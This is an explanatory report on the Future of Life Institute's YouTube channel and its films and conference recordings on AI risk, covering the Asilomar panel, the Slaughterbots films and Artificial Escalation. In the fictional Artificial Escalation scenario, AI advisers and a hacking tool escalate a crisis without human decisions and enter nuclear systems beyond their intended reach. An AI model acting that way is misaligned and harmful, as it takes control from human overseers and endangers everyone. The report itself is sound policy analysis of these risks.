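# The Future of Life Institute's YouTube channel and its films about AI risk

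## What is the channel, and what did its early conference recordings show?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. It was founded in March 2014 by the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI gives grants to researchers and presses for laws and treaties in Washington, in Brussels and at the United Nations. Its work often refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the term, describes it as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as quoted in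 Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*.

FLI's early money came largely from Elon Musk, who paid for its first research grants. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, changed FLI's scale by donating a huge holding of a coin called Shiba Inu. The gift is usually valued at $665.8 million, but BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, a news brief from a crypto exchange, reports that FLI got around $500 million for the coins. The gap is probably the difference between a paper value and a sale price. Buterin had expected FLI to raise $10–25 million from them. He has since distanced himself from the group, saying it moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy about AI. FLI still lives largely off his gift. It took in about $85,000 in 2024 and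 spent $17.4 million, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. It refuses donations from Big Tech, according to its *Finances* page.

So the videos do not have to make money. FLI makes them because it wants politicians and voters, as well as researchers, to act on its warnings, and few politicians or voters read technical papers. In its annual report, FLI describes storytelling as a way to explore possible futures and point to the policies that would lead to the good ones. In 2024 it spent $2.1 million, about an eighth of its total spending, on education and outreach, which covers much besides video.

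The YouTube channel holds short fiction films, conference recordings, podcast interviews, films about the winners of FLI's annual award, and explainers. Some dates give the order in which the main pieces appeared:

- **30 January 2017:** a conference panel, "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?", under the date that Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) gives on the panellist's own website.
- **21 February 2017:** the rest of that conference, which Conn (2017), in *BAI Videos*, gathered on one page of FLI's site.
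- **November 2017:** *Slaughterbots*, a fiction film about autonomous weapons, with a sequel in 2021.
- **2023:** *Artificial Escalation*, a fiction film about AI in nuclear command.
- **3 October 2025:** "Superintelligent AI – Our Best or Worst Idea?", which the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligent AI* (2025) page presents.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

FLI held its first conference in private, from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, with no journalists and a rule that nobody would share a talk or a remark without the speaker's permission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) page has a group photograph captioned with about 80 names, including Musk, Bostrom, all three founders of DeepMind (the London AI laboratory that Google had bought the year before), Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI at the end of that year, and Stuart Russell, co-author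 of the standard AI textbook. Economists and lawyers also came, because the programme gave as much time to jobs and liability as to the far future.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) notice, most speakers let FLI post their material, but the programme page has only slides and no videos. Thirteen of the 17 scheduled speakers have a file there. Musk and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, are among the four who don't. It is a pity that Musk's talk is missing, because he spoke in the session that now looks most interesting, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" An intelligence explosion is the runaway process that might begin once an AI is good enough at AI research to improve itself. Bostrom, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman gave the other talks in that session. Two years later, all four men sat on the filmed panel, which had nearly the same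 title, so the famous recording partly repeats a discussion they had already held in private.

The Puerto Rico meeting produced two things at the time, an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI and a $10 million donation from Musk for research on keeping AI safe. Participants signed the letter at or after the meeting, including one whose entry appears on the website of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Stephen Hawking also signed. FLI awarded about $7 million of Musk's donation to 37 projects in the first round.

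### Asilomar, January 2017

The grant winners reported on their work two years later at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast where geneticists had met in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA. A workshop for them came just before the main event, Beneficial AI 2017, which ran from 5 to 8 January. It too was private, but this time FLI filmed it and then asked each speaker for permission to publish.

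The conference schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) links to videos of talks by Russell, Hassabis, Bostrom, the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, along with a conversation in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman discussed what makes people happy. There are also panels on jobs, law, ethics and policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI is on the law panel, and Dario Amodei, who was then also at OpenAI and later co-founded its rival Anthropic, is on one about technical research. Shane Legg of DeepMind gave a talk on superintelligence that has no video of its own. The workshop has slides but no recordings, which is a larger loss because one of its sessions was a "red-team" panel on what could go wrong with AGI, with Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence.

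The conference's official product was a written list, the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. FLI's staff first condensed existing reports into a draft list and surveyed the guests about it before they arrived. Small groups then argued over the wording on site, sometimes producing several versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. The final list kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). It begins with research funding and cooperation, then covers privacy, human control and a warning against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and ends with strict controls on self-improving AI and the principle that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) page now shows 5,720 signatures,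 and the California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a state resolution, reproduces the principles in full.

A 90% threshold favours sentences that almost nobody can object to. One guest, a blogger, called most of the principles "generic platitudes" in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), and reported that the debate over them nearly came to blows at some lunch tables. The published list shows little of that disagreement, though FLI did publish some reservations alongside it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed but disliked the principle against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities. He agreed with it as a scientist, but he disliked the hint that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, because he worried far more about lost jobs and about terrorists using AI.

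### The superintelligence panel

On the afternoon of 7 January, Tegmark moderated "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?", a discussion among nine men: Musk, Bostrom, Hassabis, Tallinn, Kurzweil, Russell, Selman, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. He opened with a quick round limited to the answers "yes", "no" and "it's complicated", which takes up the first three minutes. According to *AI Superintelligence* (Pepping, 2017), the discussion then moves to timescales, ways to slow things down, risks and finally benefits.

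Everyone said superintelligence was possible. According to Marketing AI Institute, everyone also said it would happen, except Musk, who was clearly joking, and Bostrom, who said "probably". Harris added that only some catastrophe could prevent it.

The panellists disagreed about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, a question some press accounts confused with when human-level AI would arrive. Several expected the step to take years. Musk thought that once a machine matched the smartest and most inventive human, it might be only "a matter of days" before it outdid all of humanity. The argument for days is that a machine as good as its designers can redesign itself, and each new version does the job better and faster than the last. Selman argued that AI is a bundle of different techniques and would pass people in some areas well before others, so there might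 be no single moment to start counting from. He has been right so far about the unevenness. According to Big Think's time-stamped notes, Kurzweil said about five minutes in that people stop calling something AI once it works, and that by the time they agree AGI has arrived, it will have been around for a few years.

Harris argued that nobody knows how long it would take to build such a machine safely, so even the fifty or a hundred years that many people find reassuring may not be enough. But he also said that people suffer for lack of intelligence, and that more of it might cure cancer.

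The speakers disagreed most about what would make the outcome good. Bostrom wanted the last stage to go slowly but could not see how it would, because the first to arrive stood to gain so much. His best hope was that the leader would be far enough ahead to pause for a few months. Musk thought a good future required a fast link between brains and computers, so that people could keep up, and AI power that anyone could have, because a small group that held it alone might become dictators. These proposals conflict, because a developer with a secure enough lead to stop and check its work would also hold the concentrated power that Musk feared, whereas nobody is in a position to pause if everyone has the technology. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson asked from the audience whether AI tends towards winner-take-all markets, where whoever is ahead pulls further ahead.

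Hassabis suggested that the leading developers might agree on safety procedures and take the time to verify a system, even three years, before going on. He expected this to be hard, since a race rewards whoever cuts corners on safety, and harder still among governments. Kurzweil added that a perfectly safe AI in the hands of a totalitarian state would still be a disaster. Musk said he was no great fan of regulators but thought AI would need one, as cars and aircraft do. The fullest quotations are in a rough transcription, Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, though the speakers agreed less than that title suggests. Hassabis and Musk called for coordination or oversight, while Bostrom mostly explained why a slowdown was unlikely.

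The principles seem less informative by comparison. The fifth is that developers should cooperate and avoid cutting corners on safety, but in the video the head of a leading laboratory explains why he and his rivals may fail to. Bostrom and Musk would both have agreed with the twenty-third, that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity, but they held nearly opposite views of how to achieve this. The recordings also show who held which opinions, which is especially useful here because a policy discouraged Slate Star Codex and the other guests from reporting who had said what.

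### Who was in the room

All nine panelists answered yes in the opening round, which shows that serious people held the view but is little evidence of how common it was among AI researchers. FLI chose the panel, and two of its members, Musk and Tallinn, also sponsored the conference, according to the list in Conn. Tallinn was also a founder of FLI.

Blue and Hogan (2024) later criticised the guest list in *Getting democracy wrong*, a peer-reviewed article that compares the meeting with the 1975 one. They name leading critics of the industry who were missing, including Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. They argue that talk of distant catastrophe drew attention away from harms that automated systems were already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination. They also object that people with a financial stake in AI wrote the rules for it in private. Paul Berg, who organised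 the 1975 meeting, had warned that scientists' self-government stops working once corporate researchers dominate a field.

Some of their details are wrong. They put attendance at more than 1,000, but FLI's lists contain fewer than 160 names. They also say the AI critic Meredith Whittaker was absent, although she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another prominent critic, spoke on the law panel. But two critics among about 160 guests do not weaken the argument much, and the line-up of the superintelligence panel supports it.

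In its *Asilomar AI Principles* profile, the Future of Life Institute defends closed meetings on the ground that they help experts from industry and academia understand one another better. Slate Star Codex offers a better defence. The blogger heard a speaker describe a postdoc who studied AI safety in secret for fear of his professor, then found that the professor was secretly doing the same. A respectable, private event let people in such a field discover that their colleagues shared the worry. The blogger thought the organisers had been clever to surround one afternoon on superintelligence with days on safer subjects. He also suspected that the event created a general belief that everyone agreed, whether or not they did. And he noticed that nearly all the guests were American or European, with few contacts in China or Russia, which was a weakness in a meeting meant to help prevent an international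 arms race.

Doubters also attended FLI's conference, including LeCun and Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu. Ng had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Neither man was on the superintelligence panel. LeCun sat on a panel about how to build human-level AI and Ng on one about work, and those recordings are also public.

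## What do the two Slaughterbots films argue, and were they right?

Ten months after the Asilomar conference, FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short fiction film about autonomous weapons, a much nearer danger than superintelligence. Once switched on, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention, so a drone that a soldier steers remotely is not one. Stuart Russell, who had sat on the superintelligence panel and was the main force behind the film, compares such a weapon to a chess program. A person presses "start", and the program then chooses the moves, often in positions that nobody has seen before. Russell (2022) stresses in his essay *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that the program needs no evil intent or self-awareness to do this.

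Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. FLI made the film for the diplomats in these talks as much as for the public.

### Making the film

Russell had already addressed the CCW in 2015, where he was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans or the British. That summer he and his allies published an open letter calling for a ban. Although 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it, the governments that mattered most did not change their position.

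The idea of a film came partly from Russell's meeting with a very senior US defence official. The official had checked with his experts and assured Russell, "with a straight face", that armed machines would not seize power like Skynet, the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films. Russell told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if this man had no clue what the campaigners were worried about, probably nobody else did either (Crowder, 2017).

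Russell wrote a one-page treatment, then happened to meet people at the British company Space Digital who could produce it. The company wrote the script and came up with the chief executive whose sales pitch opens the film. Russell says little of his page survived. FLI provided the money once the script was roughly settled. "Slaughterbots" was one of 10 or 15 candidate names. Russell wanted to avoid the word "drones" because American officials did not want their remotely piloted aircraft included in the treaty talks. Every drone on screen is computer-generated, including the one in the chief executive's hand.

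He runs a fictional company called StratoEnergetics, and he shows a live audience its new product, a palm-sized drone with facial recognition and a small explosive charge. The drone dodges about, finds a mannequin and blows open its skull. He says nuclear weapons are obsolete because a $25 million order of these drones can kill half a city and nobody can stop them. News reports then interrupt the pitch. Unknown attackers use the drones to kill members of the US Congress, and later students at universities in several countries.

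Russell himself speaks for the last forty seconds. He says the film shows the result of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist. He thinks AI could do enormous good, "even in defense", but that letting machines choose to kill people would be "devastating to our security and freedom". He ends by saying that "the window to act is closing fast" (Common Dreams, 2017).

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, hosted the first screening in Geneva during the CCW's November 2017 meeting. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was a recording of a real one. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

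### From software to mass killing

Early campaigners had worried mostly about mistakes. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a robot that takes a child with a toy gun for a soldier. Russell came to see this emphasis as a strategic error. It invites the obvious reply, made by the American and British delegations, that automation will improve accuracy and so protect civilians. In *Slaughterbots*, the drones are accurate and kill exactly the people they were sent to kill.

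The film's argument starts with the number of people an attack requires. Flying ten thousand remotely piloted drones at once takes ten thousand pilots, and software removes that limit. Russell compares it to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because a program repeats the same steps for each customer, and the company buys more hardware when it needs to. "It's the same with death," he told Crowder. The size of an attack then depends on how much money the attacker has, and hardly at all on how many people are willing to take part.

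A weapon that carries no crew can also be very small and, if mass-produced, very cheap. Russell imagines a million of them launched together from one shipping container. He calls that a weapon of mass destruction, and in some ways a more tempting one than a nuclear bomb, because it leaves buildings standing and can pick out all the men of fighting age in a city or all the members of one religion. Whoever controls it can also raise the number of deaths from ten to a thousand to a hundred thousand without crossing any line that would alarm the rest of the world.

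Russell therefore wants a treaty to stop factories from making autonomous weapons by the million. He concedes that no treaty would stop people from building them in small numbers, but he thinks this matters little, because someone who wants a few dozen drones may as well use pilots. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. Recipes for chemical weapons are on the web and the chemistry is not complicated, yet nobody mass-produces them, partly because chemical companies have to check their customers' identities and report large orders. He also argues that a ban would serve the interests of powerful states. After American scientists warned that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread, Richard Nixon became convinced that they would make the United States less safe, and he gave them up in 1969.

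Very little of this argument depends on predictions about advanced AI. Russell thought a slaughterbot would be good enough if it worked half the time, whereas a self-driving car must almost never fail. He guessed in 2017 that a crash programme like the Manhattan Project could get slaughterbots into mass production in less than two years.

### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, the film's best-known critic, accepted that its technology was plausible. He worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. His critique appeared in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in December 2017. In the opening of CNAS's version, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that the film "works great" as a piece of propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

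He objected to four assumptions about how people and institutions would behave: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He called these "questionable, at best", and some "completely fanciful". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions in full.

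He was most scornful about defence. He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. Crowder had already asked Russell whether the chief executive's boast was just salesmanship. "Well, of course, he would say that," Russell replied, but added that he knew of no effective defence against a large swarm, though the Pentagon had been looking for one for more than a decade.

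Scharre also doubted that a treaty would help. Terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons whatever governments signed, just as they can drive cars into crowds. And it was unclear whether a ban would even cover the drones in the film, because they mostly hit the people they are meant to hit. The second objection is a good one against a treaty based on the old worry that such weapons would hit the wrong people, but it is much weaker against a treaty that forbids machines to choose human targets at all.

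Another sceptic, Peter Lee, who studies politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, questioned why anyone would bother with such drones. He pointed out that the killers in Rwanda in 1994 murdered 850,000 people in three months, mainly with machetes and garden tools. He thought selective micro-drones would cost too much for terrorists and most armies. He also recalled that governments meeting at The Hague in 1922–23 declined to outlaw bombing from aircraft because they did not want to lose its advantages.

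Russell replied to Scharre in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2018, with Tegmark and Aguirre of FLI and their colleague Ariel Conn. They wrote that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They thought history contradicted the claim that a ban would fail, and called it "at best, wishful thinking" to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

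The chemical weapons treaty is an encouraging precedent if armies find autonomous drones about as dispensable as poison gas, but the failure at The Hague is the better guide if they find the drones as useful as bombers.

In his last contribution to *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) observed that people can look at the same technology and still disagree about how it will shape the future. He partly conceded the point about terrorism. Attackers had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria, and he expected more such attacks, larger and more autonomous, but he did not expect any non-state group to reach a scale that would justify the term "mass destruction".

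*The Economist* took a position between the two sides in December 2017. It noted that palm-sized spy drones had been science fiction in 2008 but had since become commonplace, and thought that slaughterbots might seem much less fictional by 2022. But it doubted that arms control could stop them. In 2018 a Swiss government research centre tested a charge as small as the one in the film and concluded that it would very probably kill a person.

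### The sequel and its narrower demand

FLI released the second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before a CCW review conference, where members meet about every five years and can decide to start work on new rules. According to DroneDJ's *Future of Life Institute continues call to ban AI-powered drone swarms*, the film is a montage of mock newscasts about assassinations, bank robberies and attacks at polling places, in which drones follow instructions as crude as killing men or killing women. The first film was about a new product and a mysterious enemy, while the sequel shows the weapons available to almost any group with a grudge or a use for violence.

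It also makes a more specific demand. Jones (2021), in *Special Newsletter*, explains that FLI had adopted the International Committee of the Red Cross's position, which calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would still allow autonomous submarines or anti-missile systems. Russell had suggested a similar compromise to Crowder four years earlier, arguing that those machines do not scale into weapons of mass destruction.

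In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house. After a discussion that seemed to be making no progress, they considered an even narrower proposal, a ban based on size that would set a minimum weight and explosive payload. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which outlawed exploding ordnance below 400 grams. Russell thinks such a ban would be better than nothing, but he worries that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing at the limit.

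Jones also answered people who had called the first film unrealistic by saying that slaughterbots had since "been used on the battlefield". The best evidence is a 2021 UN report that Turkish-made Kargu drones hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. Russell describes the current Kargu as the size of a dinner plate, with enough explosive to destroy a vehicle. If the UN report is right, autonomous weapons attacked people, which refutes the Russian ambassador. But this was far from a mass attack by palm-sized drones, and Jones's claim holds only because FLI had by then widened "slaughterbot" to mean any weapon that finds and kills people by itself. A sceptic who commented on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that three years after the first film, nobody seemed to be publicly developing the kind of drone it showed, which suggested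 that making one was not so easy or so useful.

### How many people watched

Crowder wrote on 5 December 2017 that the first film had "hundreds of thousands" of YouTube hits, and by 22 December Scharre had reported more than 2 million views. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute's press release for the second film, *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts*, gave a figure of more than 70 million, which Prolific North's *Space Film & VFX releases sequel to viral film Slaughterbots* repeated.

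Both numbers could be correct. They are four years apart, and the larger one presumably includes views of copies on other channels and social networks, while a YouTube counter covers a single upload. But the Future of Life Institute's *Press Materials* page gives no breakdown by platform, so outsiders cannot check the total or tell how much of it comes from short clips or videos that played automatically, and the 70 million is best treated as FLI's own estimate. A few months after the press release, Russell wrote only that millions had seen the film. The sequel passed 2 million views on YouTube within eight days, and DroneDJ reported more than 3 million.

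Press coverage was wide and mostly friendly, although a CNN writer who called the first film the most nightmarish of 2017 also thought the campaign had become sensationalistic since the sober open letters of 2015. Russell noticed that news outlets gradually began to illustrate stories about autonomous weapons with stills from *Slaughterbots* instead of pictures of the Terminator. This may be the film's clearest success, since he had made it to stop people from associating these weapons with Skynet.

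### What the drone wars have shown

Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that a working prototype was already possible and that the remaining barrier was mass production. The war in Ukraine removed that barrier for small attack drones in general. An analyst quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* put production of one small type, piloted over a video link, at 1.5 million or more. According to *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, a 2026 essay that restates the films' thesis, a drone with a pack of explosives costs about $500. At that price, the $25 million order in the first film would buy 50,000 drones, so the sales pitch no longer sounds absurd.

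Yet most of these drones are not slaughterbots. *Drones* (2024), a blog post that looks back at the film, concludes that the war had not yet produced any, though it had made precision strikes ten to a hundred times cheaper and put them within reach of small groups and even individuals. The continuing role of pilots weakens Russell's argument. He had said that human pilots could handle a few dozen drones but not tens of thousands, and armies have since used far more than that with human pilots. Pilots still cannot fly a million drones at once, so his argument from scale holds for a single sudden massacre. But a long war has turned out to need much less autonomy than he expected.

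Scharre was right that defences exist. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point lists jamming, physical barriers and interceptors, so his suggestion of chicken wire was reasonable. But he was too confident that such defences would be enough. His own think tank, CNAS, warned in *Countering the Swarm* (2025) that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm American forces and that the United States could lose a war over Taiwan as a result. It also warned that unrealistic tests give the military "a false sense of confidence" in its prototypes. Part of the problem is the number of drones. Inside Unmanned Systems imagines a defender who builds 1,000 missiles a month, each with a 95% chance of a kill, against an enemy who flies 5,000 drone sorties. The missiles would bring down about 950 drones, and more than 4,000 would get through. Cheap interceptors can help, and Ukraine has built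 some that cost no more than their targets. If a well-funded army struggles to stop a swarm, unprotected civilians in a city would fare worse.

Scharre's argument about terrorism is still the stronger one. The West Point article describes the danger as serious, because the drones are affordable and the attacker runs little risk, but it describes their adoption by extremist groups as a possibility. No known attack comes close to the coordinated killings in either film. Governments have mass-produced small drones to fight other armies, but none is known to have stockpiled them to massacre civilians.

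### The treaty that has not come

A few weeks after the sequel came out, the 2021 review conference ended without a ban. A commentator in Common Dreams (2021) feared that the conference might have been the last chance to head off an arms race. FLI kept campaigning, and its *Slaughterbots* (2017) page now also lists a March 2025 video called "Slaughterbots and the urgent fight to stop them".

The next review conference took place in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set that year as the deadline for launching negotiations, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to begin them. Løvold (2026) describes what happened next in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. His account is detailed but not neutral, since he works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. A clear majority backed talks on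 a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and by Thursday evening delegates had put the key phrases in brackets. On Friday, when the conference should have ended, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that delegates were considering a non-binding deal. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still had states "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. An hour and a half later, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

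The members will spend two more years working on an instrument whose legal force is still undecided, and each can veto the result. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Tegmark complained that states had decided it was enough to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities". Activists quoted in the article say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but that this is not yet widespread.

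In December 2017, Crowder asked Russell about the chances of a ban. Russell said the chance of one within a decade was less than even, and when asked which country might obstruct the talks, he named Russia. He was right about Russia, and his estimate now looks optimistic. The decade ends in December 2027, before the CCW's new deadline. A treaty by then would have to come from outside the CCW, either from the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, or from a separate conference like the one that banned anti-personnel landmines.

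Steve Wright of Leeds Beckett University, who was more sympathetic to the film than Lee when they debated it in 2017, thought the landmine treaty had halved casualties and influenced even countries that never joined, including the United States. A treaty on autonomous weapons seems unlikely to work as well. The United States and Russia both want to be free to develop these weapons, and the war in Ukraine has given them more reason to want this than they had when the first film came out.

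## What does Artificial Escalation warn of, and is it plausible?

In July 2023, FLI released *Artificial Escalation*, a short fiction film that follows the model of *Slaughterbots* but deals with AI in nuclear command. Space Film & VFX, the company behind the *Slaughterbots* sequel, produced it. The film is set in 2032, when the United States and China have both built AI into the systems that control their nuclear weapons, hoping for better intelligence and more time to think. But when a crisis comes, American, Chinese and Taiwanese commanders find that everything has sped up.

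### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network through which leaders detect attacks and order or withhold nuclear strikes. The American network consists of more than 200 programmes and controls over 3,700 weapons. Specialists call its mission "always/never", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). The weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order.

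Satellites and radars first have to detect a launch. Analysts then combine the warning with other intelligence, advisers put options to the president, and if he orders a strike, the network carries the order to the crews. AI could do part of the work at any of these stages. The United States already uses simple, rule-based AI to merge early-warning data from several command centres. Specialists at the Federation's workshop worried little about this use, or about software that predicts when a part will fail, and much more about AI that plans attacks, guesses an enemy's intentions or advises a president. Even the way a screen presents a warning could matter. A green box reading "missile fueling identified" is much less alarming than a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected", though both might describe the same event.

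For now, the Pentagon is prioritizing other uses of AI. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, June 2026), co-written by *Slaughterbots* critic Paul Scharre, judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Much of the American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system is also too old to run modern AI.

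### From a stray drone to nuclear war

The Future of Life Institute published a written backstory to *Artificial Escalation*, which tells a longer version of the story and includes notes on the research behind it. In it, the head of StratoEnergetics, the fictional company from *Slaughterbots*, sells the American military an AI adviser called TLDR in 2027. Its developers train it on simulations until its advice closely matches that of human experts, and it gives good advice in several minor crises over Taiwan. China builds a similar system. The Pentagon programme that TLDR plugs into is real, and aims to connect the whole American military in a single command network.

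On 26 October 2032, a Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwanese airspace. TLDR offers several responses, and Taiwan's commanders choose to shoot the drone down. FLI cites a 2022 study, *Algorithms and Influence*, which suggests that strategists forgive an enemy's AI errors less readily than human ones. China's commanders retaliate with an AI hacking tool, intending only a small test. Taiwan's network connects to the American one, which connects to NC3, although Washington has publicly denied it. The tool's designers discouraged it from entering nuclear systems but never made this impossible, and the tool gets in through a fax machine in Nebraska.

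TLDR detects the intrusion and requests a higher alert, which an American operator accepts. The next few steps take less than half a minute and involve no human decision. A Chinese monitoring system registers the American alert and raises its own. TLDR then readies American missile defences, which it is allowed to do without approval. Chinese experts have taught their system to expect this at the start of an American first strike, so it begins to move and protect China's missiles, and American sensors detect that. In fact, American planners meant to ready the defences late in a crisis to avoid alarming China. FLI's notes on this part of the film cite academic work on how China and the United States might slide into nuclear war by accident.

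People now rejoin the process, but they mostly follow the machines' suggestions. TLDR is receiving contradictory data unlike anything in its training. It recommends DEFCON 2, the second-highest American alert level, and officers accept this almost as if it were an order. Chinese commanders accept advice to move small underwater drones closer to American missile submarines. These drones may attack only on a coded order, but they also have instructions to destroy themselves to avoid capture. When the USS *Nebraska* fires a decoy torpedo at one, the drone blows itself up beside the hull, and the submarine sinks with 162 warheads aboard. The two sides try to contact each other but fail because they never set up reliable channels.

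Humans make the last decisions. After about 25 minutes of debate, the American president approves a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese warheads. FLI cites the precedent of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Taiwan believes an invasion has begun and fires 34 conventional cruise missiles of a type that can also carry nuclear warheads. China concludes that an American first strike is under way and launches its remaining 376 land-based warheads, an hour and a half after its drone went astray. The United States fires back four minutes later.

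FLI's notes show that most of the story's elements exist, but barely address how likely the whole sequence is. Stuxnet took years to prepare, while the Americans in the story disable 176 warheads within half an hour. The ending also seems exaggerated. In the backstory, nearly 8 billion people are left to starve, but according to FLI's own page for the film, nuclear winter could kill two people in three. The war also depends on several things besides AI: missiles in Taiwan that might be nuclear, a Chinese policy of launching on warning, the lack of a hotline, and a president willing to sabotage Chinese nuclear weapons in the middle of a crisis.

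### Why a human in the loop may not be enough

FLI argued its case in *‘Artificial Escalation’*, an article by Aguirre, Tegmark and their colleague Emilia Javorsky that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the day before the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. The article describes a way of losing control in which people hand it over willingly and believe that they still have it, with no rogue machine or malicious user involved.

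Lack of time is one reason this could happen. AI might help, because a system that analyses a warning faster leaves leaders longer to think, as Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions. At a later meeting, summarised in the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a panellist argued that delay is useful in itself, since human channels such as diplomacy make countries slower and more restrained.

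People also tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Stanislav Petrov, whom FLI has honoured for averting nuclear war, is the famous counterexample. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov treated the alarm as false because he doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. His case shows that a person can catch a false alarm, but he had obvious reasons for doubt. An officer may have no such reasons if a system with a good record presents a detailed and consistent picture of an attack.

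That picture might still be wrong. Nobody has data from a war between two nuclear powers, so developers would have to train an AI largely on simulations, which rely on guesses about how the enemy would behave. Neural networks, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, reach conclusions in ways that even experts often cannot explain, so an officer with only a few minutes could not check the reasoning.

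The film is named after the feedback between the two sides' machines. FLI's policy recommendations, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), define artificial escalation as a loop in which each side's AI responds to the other's AI rather than to human judgment. FLI compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another helped cause American share prices to plunge. Prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon, after futures trading automatically paused for a few seconds. Nuclear powers have no equivalent of an exchange that can halt both sides' systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) proposes technical talks on a similar safeguard, automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI actions leading towards nuclear escalation.

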